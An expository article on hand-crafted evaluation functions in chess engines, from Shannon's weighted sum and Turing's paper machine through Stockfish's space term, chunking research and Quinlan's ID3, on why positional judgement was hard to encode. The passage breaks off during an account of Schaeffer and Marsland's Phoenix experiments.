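# Hand-crafted evaluation functions in chess engines and the difficulty of encoding positional judgement

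## How a chess program scores a position

A chess program, or engine, chooses a move by searching through possible moves and replies. Its evaluation function gives each position at the end of the search a numerical score for how good it is for one side. For about seventy years, people wrote these functions by hand. They chose which properties of a position should count, wrote a test for each, and decided how many points it was worth, though in later decades computers often helped set the points. Programmers call this a hand-crafted evaluation. The strongest engines now use a small neural network instead, with numbers that were not set by hand.

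Describing positional judgement precisely was usually harder than programming it. Strong players can often tell at a glance which side stands better, but they can't explain much of that judgement in terms a computer could use. Other players understand what it means to call a rook "well placed", but a program needs a test that gives a definite answer in every possible position, and a numerical value to assign to the result. People spent most of the history of hand-crafted evaluation looking for such tests, largely by trial and error.

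### Why the search has to stop

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, pointed out in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) that because chess has no dice or hidden cards, every position is already a win for White, a win for Black or a draw if both sides play perfectly. His paper laid out the plan that most later chess programs followed. A perfect evaluation function would need only three values, +1, 0 and −1, and a program that had one could play perfectly by looking a single move ahead. Some games have such a function. In Nim, two players take matches from piles. If the pile sizes are written in binary, one under the other, and every column has an even number of ones, the player about to move loses against correct play.

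Nobody knows a rule like that for chess. The alternative is to follow every line of play to its end and work backwards, and Shannon calculated how long that would take. A typical position allows about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side creates roughly a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 moves a side creates 10¹²⁰ lines. A machine that examined one line every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. Faster hardware would not make this feasible, so a program has to stop after a few moves, with the game still undecided, and score the positions it has reached.

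Minimax turns those numbers into a move. In Shannon's small example, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each, giving nine final positions, with high scores good for White. Black will pick the reply with the lowest score, so each White move is worth only the lowest of its three scores. These are +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move worth +1, even if another move would lead to a far better position should Black blunder. A deeper search repeats this step from the final positions back to the current one, taking the lowest score where Black is to move and the highest where White is.

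Programmers count depth in plies, a ply being one move by one player. A forced mate in five moves, for example, takes nine plies to find, according to the documentation of Stockfish, a free engine that regularly wins the computer championships. Every extra ply multiplies the work by about 30. Looking three moves ahead for each side means examining about 10⁹ positions, which would take more than 16 minutes for a single move at one microsecond per position, a speed Shannon thought very optimistic. Alpha-beta pruning avoids much of this work without changing the result, because it drops a move as soon as one reply shows it to be worse than a move already examined. Riskier shortcuts reduce the work far more. Stockfish 15.1 followed only about 1.5 moves per ply on average at high depths, but it can miss a short mate that plain minimax would have found.

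A search that stops at a fixed depth can also stop in the middle of an exchange. Suppose the last ply is White's queen taking Black's queen. Black will recapture, but the search has ended, so White is counted as a queen ahead. Shannon concluded that an evaluation function of this kind only makes sense in "relatively quiescent positions", where no exchange is under way. He proposed a rough test: a position is unsettled if a piece is attacked by something of lower value, or by more pieces than defend it. The program should then play the line on until the position settles, up to a limit of perhaps ten moves, before scoring it.

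### The weighted sum

Most hand-crafted evaluations have the same simple form. A feature is a property of the position that the program can detect, and its weight is the number of points it adds or takes away. The program multiplies each feature by its weight and adds everything up. Shannon's version of 1950 comes to this, with Δ for White's number minus Black's:

f(P) = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1ΔM + …

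K, Q, R, B, N and P on the right-hand side count kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D counts doubled pawns (two on the same column), S backward pawns (left behind by their neighbours and unable to advance safely) and I isolated pawns (no friendly pawn on either neighbouring column). M is mobility, the number of legal moves a side has. The king is weighted at 200, more than everything else on the board combined, so that the score accounts for checkmate. Shannon described the 0.5 and the 0.1 as his own rough estimate, and the dots at the end stand for the many terms he left out.

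A position with few pieces illustrates how a program calculates a score. White has a king on g1, a rook on d1 and pawns on a2, b2, f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a rook on a8 and pawns on a7, c7, f7, g7 and h7. Neither side can capture anything, so the position is quiet enough to score.

| Term | White | Black | Difference | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kings | 1 | 1 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
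| Rooks | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Pawns | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Isolated pawns | 0 | 2 | −2 | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| Legal moves | 24 | 17 | +7 | 0.1 | +0.7 |
| Total | | | | | +1.7 |

White comes out 1.7 pawns ahead with no extra material, and most players would prefer to be White here. Each king has two moves and each set of pawns has ten, so the mobility difference of seven comes entirely from the rooks. White's rook has twelve moves, while Black's has five because its own pawn blocks it. Shannon's formula has no term for well-placed rooks, but White's rook gets some credit through the count of moves. This credit is crude, because the formula adds the same 0.1 for every move, including one that puts the rook on d8, where Black can capture it without losing anything in return.

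Later programs also scored positions by adding up terms, but they used more of them. *Chess* (Cafiero, 2026), a page of university course notes, reproduces a middlegame evaluation from Stockfish's hand-crafted period that adds up eleven terms, several of which are large calculations themselves. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, evaluated positions using thousands of features.

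### Where the sum goes wrong

In another position, White has a king on g5, a bishop on e4 and a pawn on h5 against a lone Black king on h8. White is a bishop and a pawn up, which gives +4. The pawn is isolated, which takes off 0.5. White has 21 legal moves to Black's two, which adds 1.9. The formula gives +5.4, more than the value of a rook, but the position is a draw. White can win only by promoting the pawn on h8, a dark square. The bishop moves on light squares and can never attack that corner, so Black's king can stay there, and any attempt to force it out ends in stalemate.

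Searching further does little to correct the score, because White can keep the bishop and pawn indefinitely, and most lines still end around +5 a few plies later. A programmer can fix this case with a rule that returns zero when the bishop is the wrong colour, the only pawn is on the edge and the defending king has reached the corner. Shannon meant his formula for the middle game and said that endings needed a separate program. But in the middle game it is usually much harder to specify in advance when a rule should stop applying.

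Shannon expected this kind of trouble. He wrote that the maxims in chess books generalise from a great many games and are only statistically valid: "Probably any chess principle can be contradicted by particular counter examples." He also saw that the books would be of little use to a programmer. A human reader can pick up the general idea from one or two examples, but a programmer has to write down the situation exactly for a computer, with all its limitations and special cases. Eliot Slater, a psychiatrist, took up the same difficulty in a reply to Shannon that year, *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility* (1950). He wrote that a skilled player's concepts are "both subtle and complex" and that the programmer will have to reduce them to their simplest form.

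### Positional and tactical play

Chess players distinguish tactics from positional play. Tactics are short forcing sequences with a concrete result, such as a fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once and wins one of them. Positional judgement concerns lasting advantages that do not depend on a forced gain, such as a safer king, healthier pawns or a more mobile bishop. In Shannon's design, the evaluation function would cover effects that outlast the lines the machine calculates, and the search would handle tactics such as forks and discovered checks.

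He added that there is no sharp boundary, and for a program the boundary moves with the depth of its search. A weak pawn that will fall in eight moves is a positional matter for a program that searches six plies ahead, but a twenty-ply search can find the loss of the pawn directly.

A rook on an open file is the standard example of a positional advantage. A rook moves in straight lines, so it needs a file (a column of the board) without pawns. A file with no pawns is open, and a file with pawns of only one colour is half-open, which mainly helps the player who has none there. In the rook position scored above, the d- and e-files are open, the c-file is half-open for White and the b-file is half-open for Black. A rook may gain nothing from an open file for a dozen moves and then use it to enter the enemy position, typically on the opponent's second rank, where it attacks pawns from the side.

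A closed file may also open when a pawn captures an enemy pawn. A pawn that can make such a capture is called a lever. A rook behind a lever can be very well placed, but a mobility count gives it almost no credit because it has hardly any legal moves.

In an appendix, Shannon listed features he thought belonged in a fuller formula, including a rook on an open or half-open file, a rook on the seventh rank and doubled rooks. He gave them no weights. He described their values as "open to considerable debate" and wanted an experimental procedure to settle them.

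### Centipawns and Elo

Engines usually report scores in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. On this scale, the rook position above scores +170, an isolated pawn subtracts 50 and each legal move adds 10. Because a neural network's output is much less tied to material, Stockfish now uses data from games against itself to adjust its scores so that +1.00 means a 50 per cent chance of winning against an equally strong opponent. A score of +1.00 therefore means something slightly different in old and new engines.

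Centipawns rate positions. To find out whether a new feature or a new weight improves a program, its author has to let the program play, and Elo is the scale for the result. It predicts a player's average score from a difference in rating. If the player has rating A and the opponent has rating B, the expected score per game is:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

A win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of about 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91, or odds of ten to one. The Stockfish developers announced that version 19 had gained up to 44 points over version 18, and a 44-point lead gives an expected score of about 0.56.

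Berg stresses in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* that the expected score is not the chance of winning, because strong players draw so often. Stockfish's documentation gives the example of a match in which one engine has 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. It scores 58.5 out of 100, which corresponds to a rating lead of only about 60 points. The formula also ignores the advantage of moving first, which Berg estimates at about 35 points from some 2.1 million games between players rated 2000 or more. Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, found that this advantage grows with strength, from 19 points where the two players' ratings average 1800 to 36 where they average 2400.

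Testing evaluation functions this way has two limits. A rating has meaning only within the pool of opponents that produced it, so an engine's 3,500 and a grandmaster's 2,700 are not on the same scale. Detecting a small difference between top engines also typically takes tens of thousands of games.

### A program on paper

In 1948, Alan Turing and the economist David Champernowne wrote a set of rules for a machine to play chess. No computer could carry them out yet, so Turing worked through them with pencil and paper. Each move took him more than half an hour, according to *Reconstructing Turing's "Paper Machine"* (Friedel and Kasparov, 2017). He described the rules in a 1953 essay, which appears in *The Essential Turing* (2004).

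Turing's scheme resembled Shannon's, with a short search that followed captures until the position was "dead". Turing scored material as a ratio, White's total divided by Black's, where Shannon took the difference. The ratio favours exchanging pieces when ahead. A lead of 30 points to 27 scores 1.11, and a trade of queens, at 10 points each, raises it to 1.18 (20 to 17). Turing used positional features only to choose between moves that scored equally on material. A piece earned the square root of its number of moves, so gaining a first move counted for much more than gaining a tenth or eleventh. A pawn earned 0.2 for each rank it advanced.

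In 1952 Turing played a game by these rules against a colleague, Alick Glennie, and lost in 29 moves. On the seventh move, the highest-scoring option was to push the pawn in front of the king's rook two squares. It scored 1.1, with 0.4 for advancing the pawn two ranks and 0.7 for increasing the rook's available moves from one to three. Turing described this move and the next, the same push on the other wing, as "Most inappropriate moves from a positional point of view."

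Half a century later, the software company ChessBase programmed Turing's rules, and its engine differed from the recorded game on the first move. Turing had advanced his king's pawn two squares, a normal opening move. The engine advanced it one, because Turing's king safety rule subtracts more when the king has more empty space around it, and this penalty outweighed the extra 0.2 for the longer step. Mathias Feist, who wrote the engine, thinks Turing never calculated the shorter move because as a chess player he knew it was not logical. This guess is plausible, and if it is right, Turing chose the move by judgement rather than by calculation. He called the rules "a caricature of my own play" when describing their weakness, having drawn them from an "introspective analysis" of his own thinking at the board.

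## What grandmasters could not explain to programmers

Stefan Meyer-Kahlen, who wrote the engine Shredder, noticed that in some positions his program made a particularly bad positional move. He asked a strong player what was wrong with it, hoping for an answer he could turn into a feature, such as a misplaced piece or a pawn weakness. The player replied, "Nah, you just don't play like that". *Neural Networks for Chess* (Klein, 2022) retells the story from a podcast about Meyer-Kahlen and does not identify the move or the player.

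Frederic Friedel, a co-founder of ChessBase and Kasparov's computer adviser, once asked the American grandmaster Walter Browne who was better in a position where both sides had the same number of pawns and pieces and controlled the same number of squares. Browne said that White was winning because White controlled more space. When Friedel pointed out that the numbers were equal, Browne said that some of the squares didn't count: "They aren't important." Two years later Friedel showed the position to Max Euwe, world champion from 1935 to 1937, who gave the same verdict for the same reason. When Friedel counted the squares for him, Euwe dismissed some of them too.

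Friedel told this story to a New York Times reporter for *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* (1997). The reporter presents it as an episode from the development of Fritz, ChessBase's engine, but Euwe died in 1981, ten years before the first Fritz went on sale. Friedel did know Euwe, the first of the twelve world champions he met, according to the introduction to his *Frederic's Mates* (2022). The article has no diagram of the position, so a reader can't check whether White was winning. Both stories are anecdotes, told years later by people who had a point to make. The agreement between Browne and Euwe is still some evidence that they saw something real, though two players who learned from the same books could share a mistake.

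Meyer-Kahlen's answer gave him nothing to program. Friedel's gave him a partial rule, which was to count only the important squares, but no way to tell which squares were important.

### Counting squares

Under the simplest rule for space, a side controls a square if at least one of its pieces or pawns attacks it. The program counts the squares White controls and subtracts the number Black controls. Friedel's difficulty was that his position scores zero by this rule.

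Counting controlled squares can also favour the wrong move. Suppose White has a king on g1, a rook on d7 and pawns on b2, f2, g2 and h3, and Black has a king on g8, a rook on b8 and pawns on b7, f7, g7 and h7. White's rook attacks the pawns on b7 and f7, and Black's rook has to guard the b7 pawn. Most players would be happy to leave White's rook there. But those two pawns also block it, so it controls only 11 squares. On d5 it would control 14, the most a rook can. White's total would rise from 23 to 26, so a program that tried to maximise controlled squares would retreat the rook.

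An obvious repair is to count only central squares, for example the sixteen from c3 to f6, but this still counts squares that a player can't use. If White has a king on g1 and knights on c3 and f3, and Black has a king on g8 and pawns on d6 and e6, the score is four each. The knights control d4, e4, d5 and e5, and the pawns control c5, d5, e5 and f5. But White can't use d5 or e5, because a pawn would capture any knight that landed there.

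The programmer can therefore leave out squares that an enemy pawn attacks. White then has two squares and Black still has four, so by this rule Black has twice as much space, even though Black has only a king to use it. Space mostly helps a side with pieces that need room, so the rule needs another correction.

### The rule in Stockfish

Stockfish 12, released in 2020, still had a hand-crafted evaluation alongside its new neural network, and Debian, a free operating system, keeps a copy of the source code. The space term in that code doesn't count controlled squares at all. It measures how much room a side has behind and around its own central pawns. For White, the program does the following:

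1. It takes the twelve squares on the c-, d-, e- and f-files from the second rank to the fourth. For Black, it takes the same files from the seventh rank to the fifth.
2. It counts the squares in this area that have no White pawn on them and that no Black pawn attacks. Call this number S.
3. It counts some of those squares a second time: the ones that lie one to three squares behind a White pawn on the same file and that no Black piece or pawn attacks. Call this number B.
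4. It works out a weight, w, by taking the number of White's pieces and pawns, including the king, subtracting 3, and adding the number of blocked pawns on the whole board, up to a maximum of 9.

The score, rounded down, is then:

space = (S + B) × w² / 16

The program subtracts Black's score from White's and adds the result only to its middlegame score, which it blends with a separate endgame score as pieces leave the board. The term is zero if the remaining pieces on both sides are worth less than 12,222 points in total. A comment in the code gives the exchange of both queens, or of six knights and bishops, as examples of when this happens. Stockfish (2022) has the same formula with a limit of 11,551.

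After 1.e4 e6 2.d4 d5 3.e5 in the French Defence, White's pawns on d4 and e5 and Black's on d5 and e6 block each other, and every other piece and pawn is still at home. Chess books agree that White has more space.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Safe squares | c3, d2, d3, e2, e3, f3, f4 | c6, d7, e7, f5 |
| S | 7 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 2 |
| w | 16 − 3 + 4 = 17 | 16 − 3 + 4 = 17 |
| Score | 198 | 108 |

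White leads by 90 points in Stockfish's internal units. A pawn is worth roughly 200 of these in the endgame, so the lead is a little under half a pawn. White also controls more squares, 35 to 31.

The term gives sensible results for some changes. Black usually pushes the c-pawn two squares next to challenge White's centre, and this cuts White's lead from 90 to 36. If each side loses a knight instead, the lead falls to 80, which fits the standard advice that a cramped player should exchange pieces.

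But if each side loses its queen, the lead falls to zero, even though the pawns haven't moved and most players would still say that White had more room. White's a-pawn and h-pawn could also both stand on the fifth rank, taking squares away from Black on both wings, without changing the space score. Other terms in the evaluation would count some of this, but not as space.

Browne and Euwe dismissed particular squares in a particular position, whereas Stockfish uses the same twelve squares for White in every game. The comment above the code describes it as "aiming to improve game play in the opening", and a fixed area may be good enough for that modest purpose. But it captures much less than the grandmasters meant by space, and the formula squares a weight and divides by 16, which no grandmaster would mention. Without the diagram, we can't know how the formula would have scored Friedel's position.

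### What masters see on the board

Long before this, psychologists were studying how strong players look at a position. The best-known experiment is by Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist and chess master. He showed players a position for a few seconds, took it away, and asked them to reconstruct it about half a minute later. According to Blindfold Chess' *A Chess-Position Memory Test (from Adriaan de Groot)* (2009), the four players were Euwe, a grandmaster; de Groot himself, a master; an expert; and an average player. Exeter Chess Club's *Chess and Psychology* reports scores of 93 per cent for Euwe and de Groot, 68 for the expert and 51 for the club player.

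De Groot looked for differences in how players think ahead and found no large ones. Masters considered about as many moves as weaker players, or even fewer, but the moves they considered were better. This suggested that much of their advantage came from what they noticed when they first looked at the position.

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, tested a master, a good club player and a beginner on positions from real games and on positions with the pieces scattered at random. In one task, the player saw a board for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. With middlegame positions of 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly at the first attempt, the club player eight and the beginner four. With the random positions, all three did worse than the beginner had done on real ones, and playing strength made no difference, so the master's advantage on real positions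 was not simply a better memory.

Chase and Simon proposed that a master remembers groups of pieces, which they called chunks. To find where one chunk ended and the next began, they filmed players rebuilding a position from memory and timed the gaps between pieces. In a second task, players copied a position that stayed in view, and Chase and Simon assumed that each glance at it took in one chunk. Pieces placed within two seconds of each other in the memory task were related in much the same way as pieces placed after a single glance. They defended each other, stood side by side or were of the same kind. When the pause between pieces was longer, the relations were close to chance. The master's first chunk in a middlegame position averaged 3.8 pieces, against 2.4 for the beginner.

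This partly explains the two anecdotes. If strong players recognise a familiar formation in a second or two, they can judge the position before doing any reasoning they could report. Chase and Simon thought that this perception was "probably unavailable to conscious introspection", and that years of practice had turned slow, deliberate reasoning into something fast and unconscious. Their master complained afterwards that some of the positions looked "unreasonable", which explained about as little as what Meyer-Kahlen heard. The master was presumably Hans Berliner, whom the paper thanks for his "masterful performance as a subject". Berliner was also a chess programmer, but writing evaluation functions had evidently not enabled him to explain how he evaluated positions himself.

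The experiment tested only one player at each level. The theory predicted that all three would recall about the same number of chunks, but the master recalled more (7.7 on average in middlegame positions, against 5.3 for the beginner). Later experiments found that strong players keep a small advantage even on random boards.

For a programmer, though, the main problem is that remembering where the pieces stand is a different task from judging who is better. Of 77 of the master's chunks that Chase and Simon examined, 60 were pawn chains, castled kings or clusters of pieces of one colour. A program can detect all of these easily, but detecting a pattern doesn't establish what it is worth or when it stops mattering. A common estimate, which other researchers dispute, is that a master knows about 50,000 patterns. If that is roughly right, no interview could cover them all.

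### Knowing more than one can tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, gave a general account of this kind of failure in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), where he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a familiar face from a thousand others, for example, but usually can't say how. On this view, the players had the knowledge but not in the form of statements, so the answers they gave Meyer-Kahlen and Friedel were not evasive.

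If that is right, the reasons a player does give may be poor guides. Browne gave space as his reason but had to qualify it as soon as Friedel checked it. Perhaps he saw that White was winning and only then looked for a reason, in which case a programmer who encoded that reason would miss the judgement. Chess teachers disagree about how useful such reasons are. Klein contrasts Jeremy Silman, whose *Reassess Your Chess* teaches players to list the features of a position and choose a move from them, with Willy Hendriks, who argues in *Move First, Think Later* that players rarely find good moves that way. Turing also had trouble capturing his judgement in the rules he drew from his own play.

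But an expert's inability to state a rule is no evidence that the rule doesn't exist, and a programmer may find it by other means. Polanyi's other famous example, from *Personal Knowledge* (1958), is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers that way, along a curve that depends on the angle of the fall and on the speed. Physicists can write this rule down, but cyclists keep their balance without knowing it. The idea of tacit knowledge also can't predict which judgements will resist explanation, and experts can explain some of them. For example, Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster who worked with the Deep Blue team, described one of the machine's errors with rooks clearly enough for the programmers to correct it.

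The two conversations were also very short. Browne could point to the squares that didn't count, even if he couldn't define them. Friedel could have asked a patient grandmaster to mark the unimportant squares in a hundred positions, then looked for what they had in common. That would have been slow and might have failed, but nobody tries it in either story.

### Is chess too chaotic?

A more pessimistic explanation is that there is no good rule to find. The Deep Blue team met a similar problem when they tried to adapt Flash, a program that finds similarities in genetic patterns. They hoped it would recognise when a position resembled one from a grandmaster's game, so that Deep Blue could apply the grandmaster's ideas. It didn't work. "Chess is just too chaotic," said Joe Hoane, one of the programmers. Moving one piece by one square could change everything, and the team could find no useful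 definition of similarity.

Chaves, in *Chess Pure Strategies Are Probably Chaotic*, made this into a mathematical argument in 1998. Chaves, a physicist at the University of Costa Rica, describes a position by 64 numbers, one for each square: 0 if the square is empty, 3 for a white knight, 4 for a white bishop, and so on, with negative numbers for Black. A position is then a point in a 64-dimensional space. Because perfect play exists, there is some function g that gives the change from each position to the next:

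g(xₙ) = xₙ₊₁ − xₙ

This has the same form as a set of 64 differential equations in which time moves in steps. Most such systems that are nonlinear and have many variables are chaotic, meaning that two paths with almost the same starting point soon end up far apart. Chaves conjectures that chess is chaotic too, except when few pieces are left or one side has a forced mate or a large material lead. If so, he argues, a tiny change in a position leads to a completely different game, so an evaluation would need about as many rules as there are positions. He concludes that nobody can build a static evaluator (one that looks only at the position itself) that works for typical positions.

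The argument does reflect programmers' repeated experience that exceptions can depend on a single square. In the bishop ending from the previous section, placing the bishop one square lower, on the dark square e3, turns the draw into a win.

But a short rule about the colour of the bishop covers every ending of that type, so sensitivity to one square doesn't mean that every position needs its own rule. Chaves excludes endings with so few pieces, but his reasoning has the same gap in the middlegame. An evaluation function only has to estimate who will do better, not predict the path of the game, and two games can diverge completely and still have the same winner. Similarly, forecasters can say that July will be warmer than January even though weather is chaotic.

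As Chaves says, the conjecture is unproved because nobody knows the function g. His coding of the pieces is also arbitrary. A knight is "close" to a bishop in his space only because he gave them the numbers 3 and 4.

Chaves then partly undermines his own conclusion. He infers from Kasparov's results against Deep Blue that the human mind has "a far better static evaluator" than the machine, and he suggests trying neural networks. If people can evaluate typical positions well, good evaluation is possible. Trained networks have since become much better at it than any hand-written rules. His argument supports at most the weaker claim that a short list of rules will always have exceptions, which Shannon had already said in 1950.

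### When the grandmaster is wrong

Chaves's starting point was that grandmasters often disagree, even after careful analysis, and have argued over some fairly simple positions for fifty years or more. When two of them give opposite verdicts on a position, at least one must be wrong.

For more than a century, nearly all chess players wrongly believed that a lone knight could hold a draw against two bishops if the defender reached a certain set-up near the corner. In the 1980s Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Laboratories, used a computer to work backwards from every checkmate with those pieces. He found that the bishops usually win, although it can take 66 moves.

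In the second game of Kasparov's 1997 match with Deep Blue, the machine passed up a chance to win a pawn and improved the placement of its pieces instead. Kasparov thought a computer could not have chosen that move and suggested that a person had intervened. Klein notes that engines released the same year could find the move, and that Kasparov later wrote that he had been wrong and owed the Deep Blue team an apology. He had been using Fritz to judge what computers could do, and Fritz was then known for grabbing pawns and for weak positional evaluation.

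In other cases the human was clearly right. Klein describes a 2008 internet game between the engine Rybka and Hikaru Nakamura in which the pawns had locked the position. Rybka avoided a draw by repetition because it correctly counted that it had more material, but the extra material was useless behind the locked pawns. After more than 170 moves it still had no way through, and it eventually played a bad move and lost.

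A programmer who heard "you just don't play like that" therefore had to work out what the player meant and whether the player was right. Asking more questions might help with the first, but to settle the second he had to change the program and see whether it won more games.

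## Experiments with written chess knowledge in the 1970s and 1980s

From 1970, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) ran a yearly tournament for chess programs. A program called Chess, written by David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University, won the first three. In 1973 they replaced it with a new program that used much less chess knowledge.

### Searching every move

The early versions of Chess used knowledge to pick out a few plausible moves in each position and to score the positions at the end of the search. Shannon had recommended selecting moves in this way, which greatly reduces the number of lines to search. If each position has 30 legal moves, a full six-ply search covers 30⁶ lines, or 729 million. A program that keeps only the five most promising moves in each position covers 5⁶, or 15,625.

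But a selective program has to choose the right moves at every step. If it keeps the best move 95 per cent of the time, it keeps the whole best line over six plies only 74 per cent of the time (0.95⁶), and it can't recover a move it has discarded. Marsland and Björnsson (1997), in *From MiniMax to Manhattan*, write that selective programs often missed good moves and played poorly because of it. Choosing plausible moves also takes positional judgement, so the programmer has to encode that judgement, as in an evaluation function, and the program has to apply it in every position it visits.

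The new program, Chess 4.0, used full-width search, which examines every legal move down to a fixed depth. It did so largely because, according to Wikipedia's article *Computer chess*, it could search all the moves in the time earlier versions had spent deciding which ones to search. Alpha-beta pruning helped make this possible. According to Marsland and Björnsson, at best it visits about the square root of the number of positions that plain minimax visits, which reduces 729 million to some tens of thousands. Wall (2020), in *CHESS x.x Chess Program*, adds that the new design took advantage of faster computers.

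A full-width search reaches far more positions, many of them absurd, and the program has to score each one quickly. Slate and Atkin therefore used a simpler evaluation function and relied more on the search.

The tournament record shows no clear improvement after the change. *Chess 4.5* (Slate and Atkin, 1988), a chapter first published in 1977, lists the program's US computer titles from 1970 to 1973 and in 1975, and its second places in 1974 in both the US event and the first world championship. The program therefore had a perfect record before the change and a slightly worse one after it. But its rivals were also improving, and its results could not get better than winning every year.

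Games against people are more informative. In January 1974 Chess 4.0 entered a tournament with 50 human players at Northwestern. It scored 4½ out of 6 and tied for third place, a performance Wall rates at 1736. ChessBase rates the programs of 1970 at roughly 1400. Six games are a small sample, though, and Slate and Atkin had rewritten the whole program and given it a library of 5,000 opening positions. There is no record in these accounts of a match between the old selective search and the new one on the same computer with everything else equal.

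Peter Frey, a psychologist at Northwestern, records that in July 1976 Chess 4.5 entered the class B section of a tournament in California and won all five games, against opponents rated between 1693 and 1784. One of the losers called it the "strongest 1572 player that he had ever seen." This jump is easier to explain than the previous one, because the version that had played in the 1975 computer championship was now running on a more powerful machine. Slate and Atkin had always maintained that it was a class C player, rated below 1600, and Frey reports in *Appendix CHESS 4.5* that nobody was more surprised than they were. In a second appendix, he says that early in 1976 they had put it at about 1800, so their expectations are not entirely clear.

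In February 1977 Chess 4.5 won the Minnesota Open against players rated up to about 2000. That September its successor, Chess 4.6, beat Michael Stean, a grandmaster rated 2485, in a speed chess game, averaging seven seconds a move. Frey suggests that full-width programs may do better against people at speed chess than in tournament games. In May 1978 Chess 4.6 beat Walter Browne, the grandmaster who told Friedel that some squares didn't count, although Browne was playing 43 other opponents at the same time.

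Only a few of these gains came from better evaluation. For Chess 4.6 the programmers changed several weights, mainly to make king safety count for more, but they also improved the search and let the program calculate during its opponent's time. In April 1977 the program lost convincingly to David Levy, an international master who had bet that no program would beat him by September 1978. Frey thought Levy's style of play had exploited the program's inability to make long-range plans, a positional weakness that one or two extra plies would not have fixed.

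### King and rook against king and knight

In the late 1970s, the Australian computer scientist Ross Quinlan tested whether a computer could find rules from examples when experts couldn't state them. He used a problem that Donald Michie, a British artificial intelligence researcher, had set as a challenge. The task was to decide whether the knight's side in an endgame of king and rook against king and knight was lost within a fixed number of plies, using only features of the position and no search.

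The knight's side counts as lost if it is checkmated or loses the knight for nothing. A position is "lost in two plies" if the knight's side is to move and the rook's side can answer every move by giving mate or capturing the knight. It is "lost in three plies" if the rook's side is to move and can reach a position lost in two plies.

In one example position, White has a king on g1 and a rook on d1, and Black has a king on d5 and a knight on d8. Black is in check and must move the king off the d-file. The rook then takes the knight, so the position is lost in two plies. If Black's king is on d6 instead, it can move to c7 or e7 and protect the knight, and White can no longer take the knight without losing the rook.

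To tell the two positions apart, a program needs an attribute, Quinlan's word for a feature, that differs between them. In both, the rook gives check and the knight stands behind the king on the same line, but the distance between Black's king and knight is three squares in the first position and two in the second. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Chess (King-Rook vs. King-Knight)*, a dataset based on Quinlan's work, includes this distance as an attribute, with the values 1, 2 and more than 2.

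Quinlan's algorithm, ID3, arranges attributes into a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer leads either to another question or to a verdict. To choose the first question, it measures how uncertain the verdict is before and after each possible one. If a fraction p of the positions are lost and a fraction q are safe, the uncertainty in bits is:

H = −p log₂ p − q log₂ q

For a set of 16 positions, eight lost and eight safe, H is 1 bit. If one attribute splits them into a group with seven lost positions and one safe, and another with one lost and seven safe, the uncertainty within each group is 0.54 bits, so the attribute removes 0.46 bits. If a second attribute splits them into two groups with four lost and four safe positions each, it removes no uncertainty, so ID3 selects the first. The algorithm then repeats the calculation within each group until every group contains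 only one kind of position.

To save time, ID3 built its first tree from a sample of the positions, checked it against the rest, added some of the misclassified positions to the sample, and built another tree. Quinlan obtained correct trees for both the two-ply and three-ply problems, and they classified positions very quickly.

People still had to supply the attributes. By Quinlan's account, finding a good enough set for the three-ply problem took him about two months. If a lost position and a safe one had the same value for every attribute, no tree could separate them. The algorithm could identify such pairs, but each time Quinlan had to work out what distinguished the two positions and write a new attribute.

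In one version of the problem, a few dozen yes-or-no attributes reduced more than a million positions to 715 different descriptions, which ID3 then had to classify. Most of the simplification came from the choice of attributes, before ID3 ran. Given the attributes, ID3 could select the ones that mattered and determine how to order and combine the tests faster and more reliably than a person could.

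The task was also easier than evaluation because a computer can work out by exhaustive search whether a four-piece position is lost in three plies, so Quinlan had a correct label for every example. Nobody could produce such labels for an ordinary middlegame. Each further ply also needed new attributes, and three plies had already taken two months. Quinlan was looking for ways to have the computer propose attributes itself, but had only preliminary results.

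### The knowledge-acquisition bottleneck

Researchers met the same difficulty in medicine, geology and other fields where they built expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules. Writing the software to apply the rules was fairly quick, but getting the rules from the specialist in a form precise enough to program was slow and held up the rest of the work. Researchers called this the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck.

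Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who wrote chess and draughts programs, later applied the term to games. In his account, game programmers ran into the bottleneck early and responded by giving up quality of knowledge for speed. Slate and Atkin's 1973 change fits this description well. Quinlan tried to avoid the bottleneck by asking for examples instead of rules, but the difficulty then became defining the attributes used to describe them.

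Chess knowledge that a programmer has managed to encode may still not be worth including in a program. Schaeffer (1984) asked whether a program could have too much knowledge, and he and his colleague Tony Marsland set out to measure whether it could.

### Adding and removing knowledge

Schaeffer and Marsland (1985), in *The Utility of Expert Knowledge*, divided the knowledge in their program Phoenix into eight routines: tactics, space and mobility, pawn weaknesses, king safety, centre control, pawn structure, "incremental scores" and a planner. They then had versions of Phoenix with different routines play each other.

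The first experiment started with a version that had only the tactics routine and added the others one at a time. This version played a match against each of the seven versions with one extra routine. Schaeffer and Marsland kept the most useful addition, matched the new version against each of the six versions with one more routine, and continued until they had added every routine. This took 28 matches. The second experiment started with the complete program and removed routines in the same way.

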